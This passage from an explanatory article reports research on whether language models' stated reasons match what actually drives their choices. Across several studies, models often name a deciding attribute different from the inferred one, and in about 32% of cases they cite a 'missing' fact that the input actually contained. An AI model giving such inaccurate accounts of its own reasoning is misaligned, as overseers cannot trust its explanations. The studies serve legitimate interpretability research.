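The inferred deciding attribute is the one that contributes most to the choice the formula predicts. The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, so the models chose fairly systematically. But the attribute they named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time.

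The 61% average may be close to what guessing would produce. Only an attribute that favours the predicted option can be the inferred one, and many problems have just one or two of these. If the researchers drew the attribute levels evenly, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would match roughly 50 to 60% of the time. Some models' reports were also evidently much more informative than others'. GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning matched 85.2% of the time on policy questions, while GPT-5-nano with little reasoning matched 36.8% of the time on software.

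Many of the mismatches occurred when the two strongest attributes contributed about equally, so it hardly matters which one the model named. In the quarter of cases where the strongest attribute had the largest lead, the model named a different one 11.0% of the time, compared with 42.0% in the quarter where the lead was smallest. For this comparison, Freedman and Toni inferred the deciding attribute from the model's actual choice.

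The researchers also tested the attributes by removing them. In 314 cases where the model's stated attribute differed from the inferred one, removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the stated one changed it 36.0% of the time. So the formula was the better guide to what the choice depended on. The stated attribute may have mattered too, but some choices would probably have changed even with nothing removed, since two answers to the same problem differed about 27% of the time in the main experiment, when the researchers varied the order of presentation and sampled repeatedly.

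### Supplying the missing fact

If a model says it rejected an option because the description lacked some fact, a researcher can test that reason by adding the fact. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using quiz questions in which each possible answer, or "candidate", had a short profile. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence, adapted from another film's profile, saying that the director had died in 2010, and asked again in a new conversation. Llama then chose that film and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, Llama kept its original choice.

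That example worked unusually well. In Rastogi's test of three small models on about 380 questions, the choice moved to the edited option only with the missing fact on 25 questions, and only with the irrelevant sentence on 7. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 18 questions, or about 5%. With three other models the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

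In a version with six options, the same irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named as rejected than to one it had not mentioned. The named option was probably the runner-up, so a small change could more easily switch the choice to it. The sentences that supplied the missing fact also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, and the effect was weaker among pairs whose sentences were most similar in naturalness.

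In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact described as missing. Those reasons misdescribed the model's input, and a reader can confirm this without running the model again.

For the other complaints, adding the missing fact can't settle whether the model's stated reason caused its answer. A model may reject a film because the date is missing, and still reject it for other reasons once the date is added. A model that does switch is making a second decision with new information. Rastogi concludes that the cause of the original decision is still unknown, even where the stated reason passed the test.
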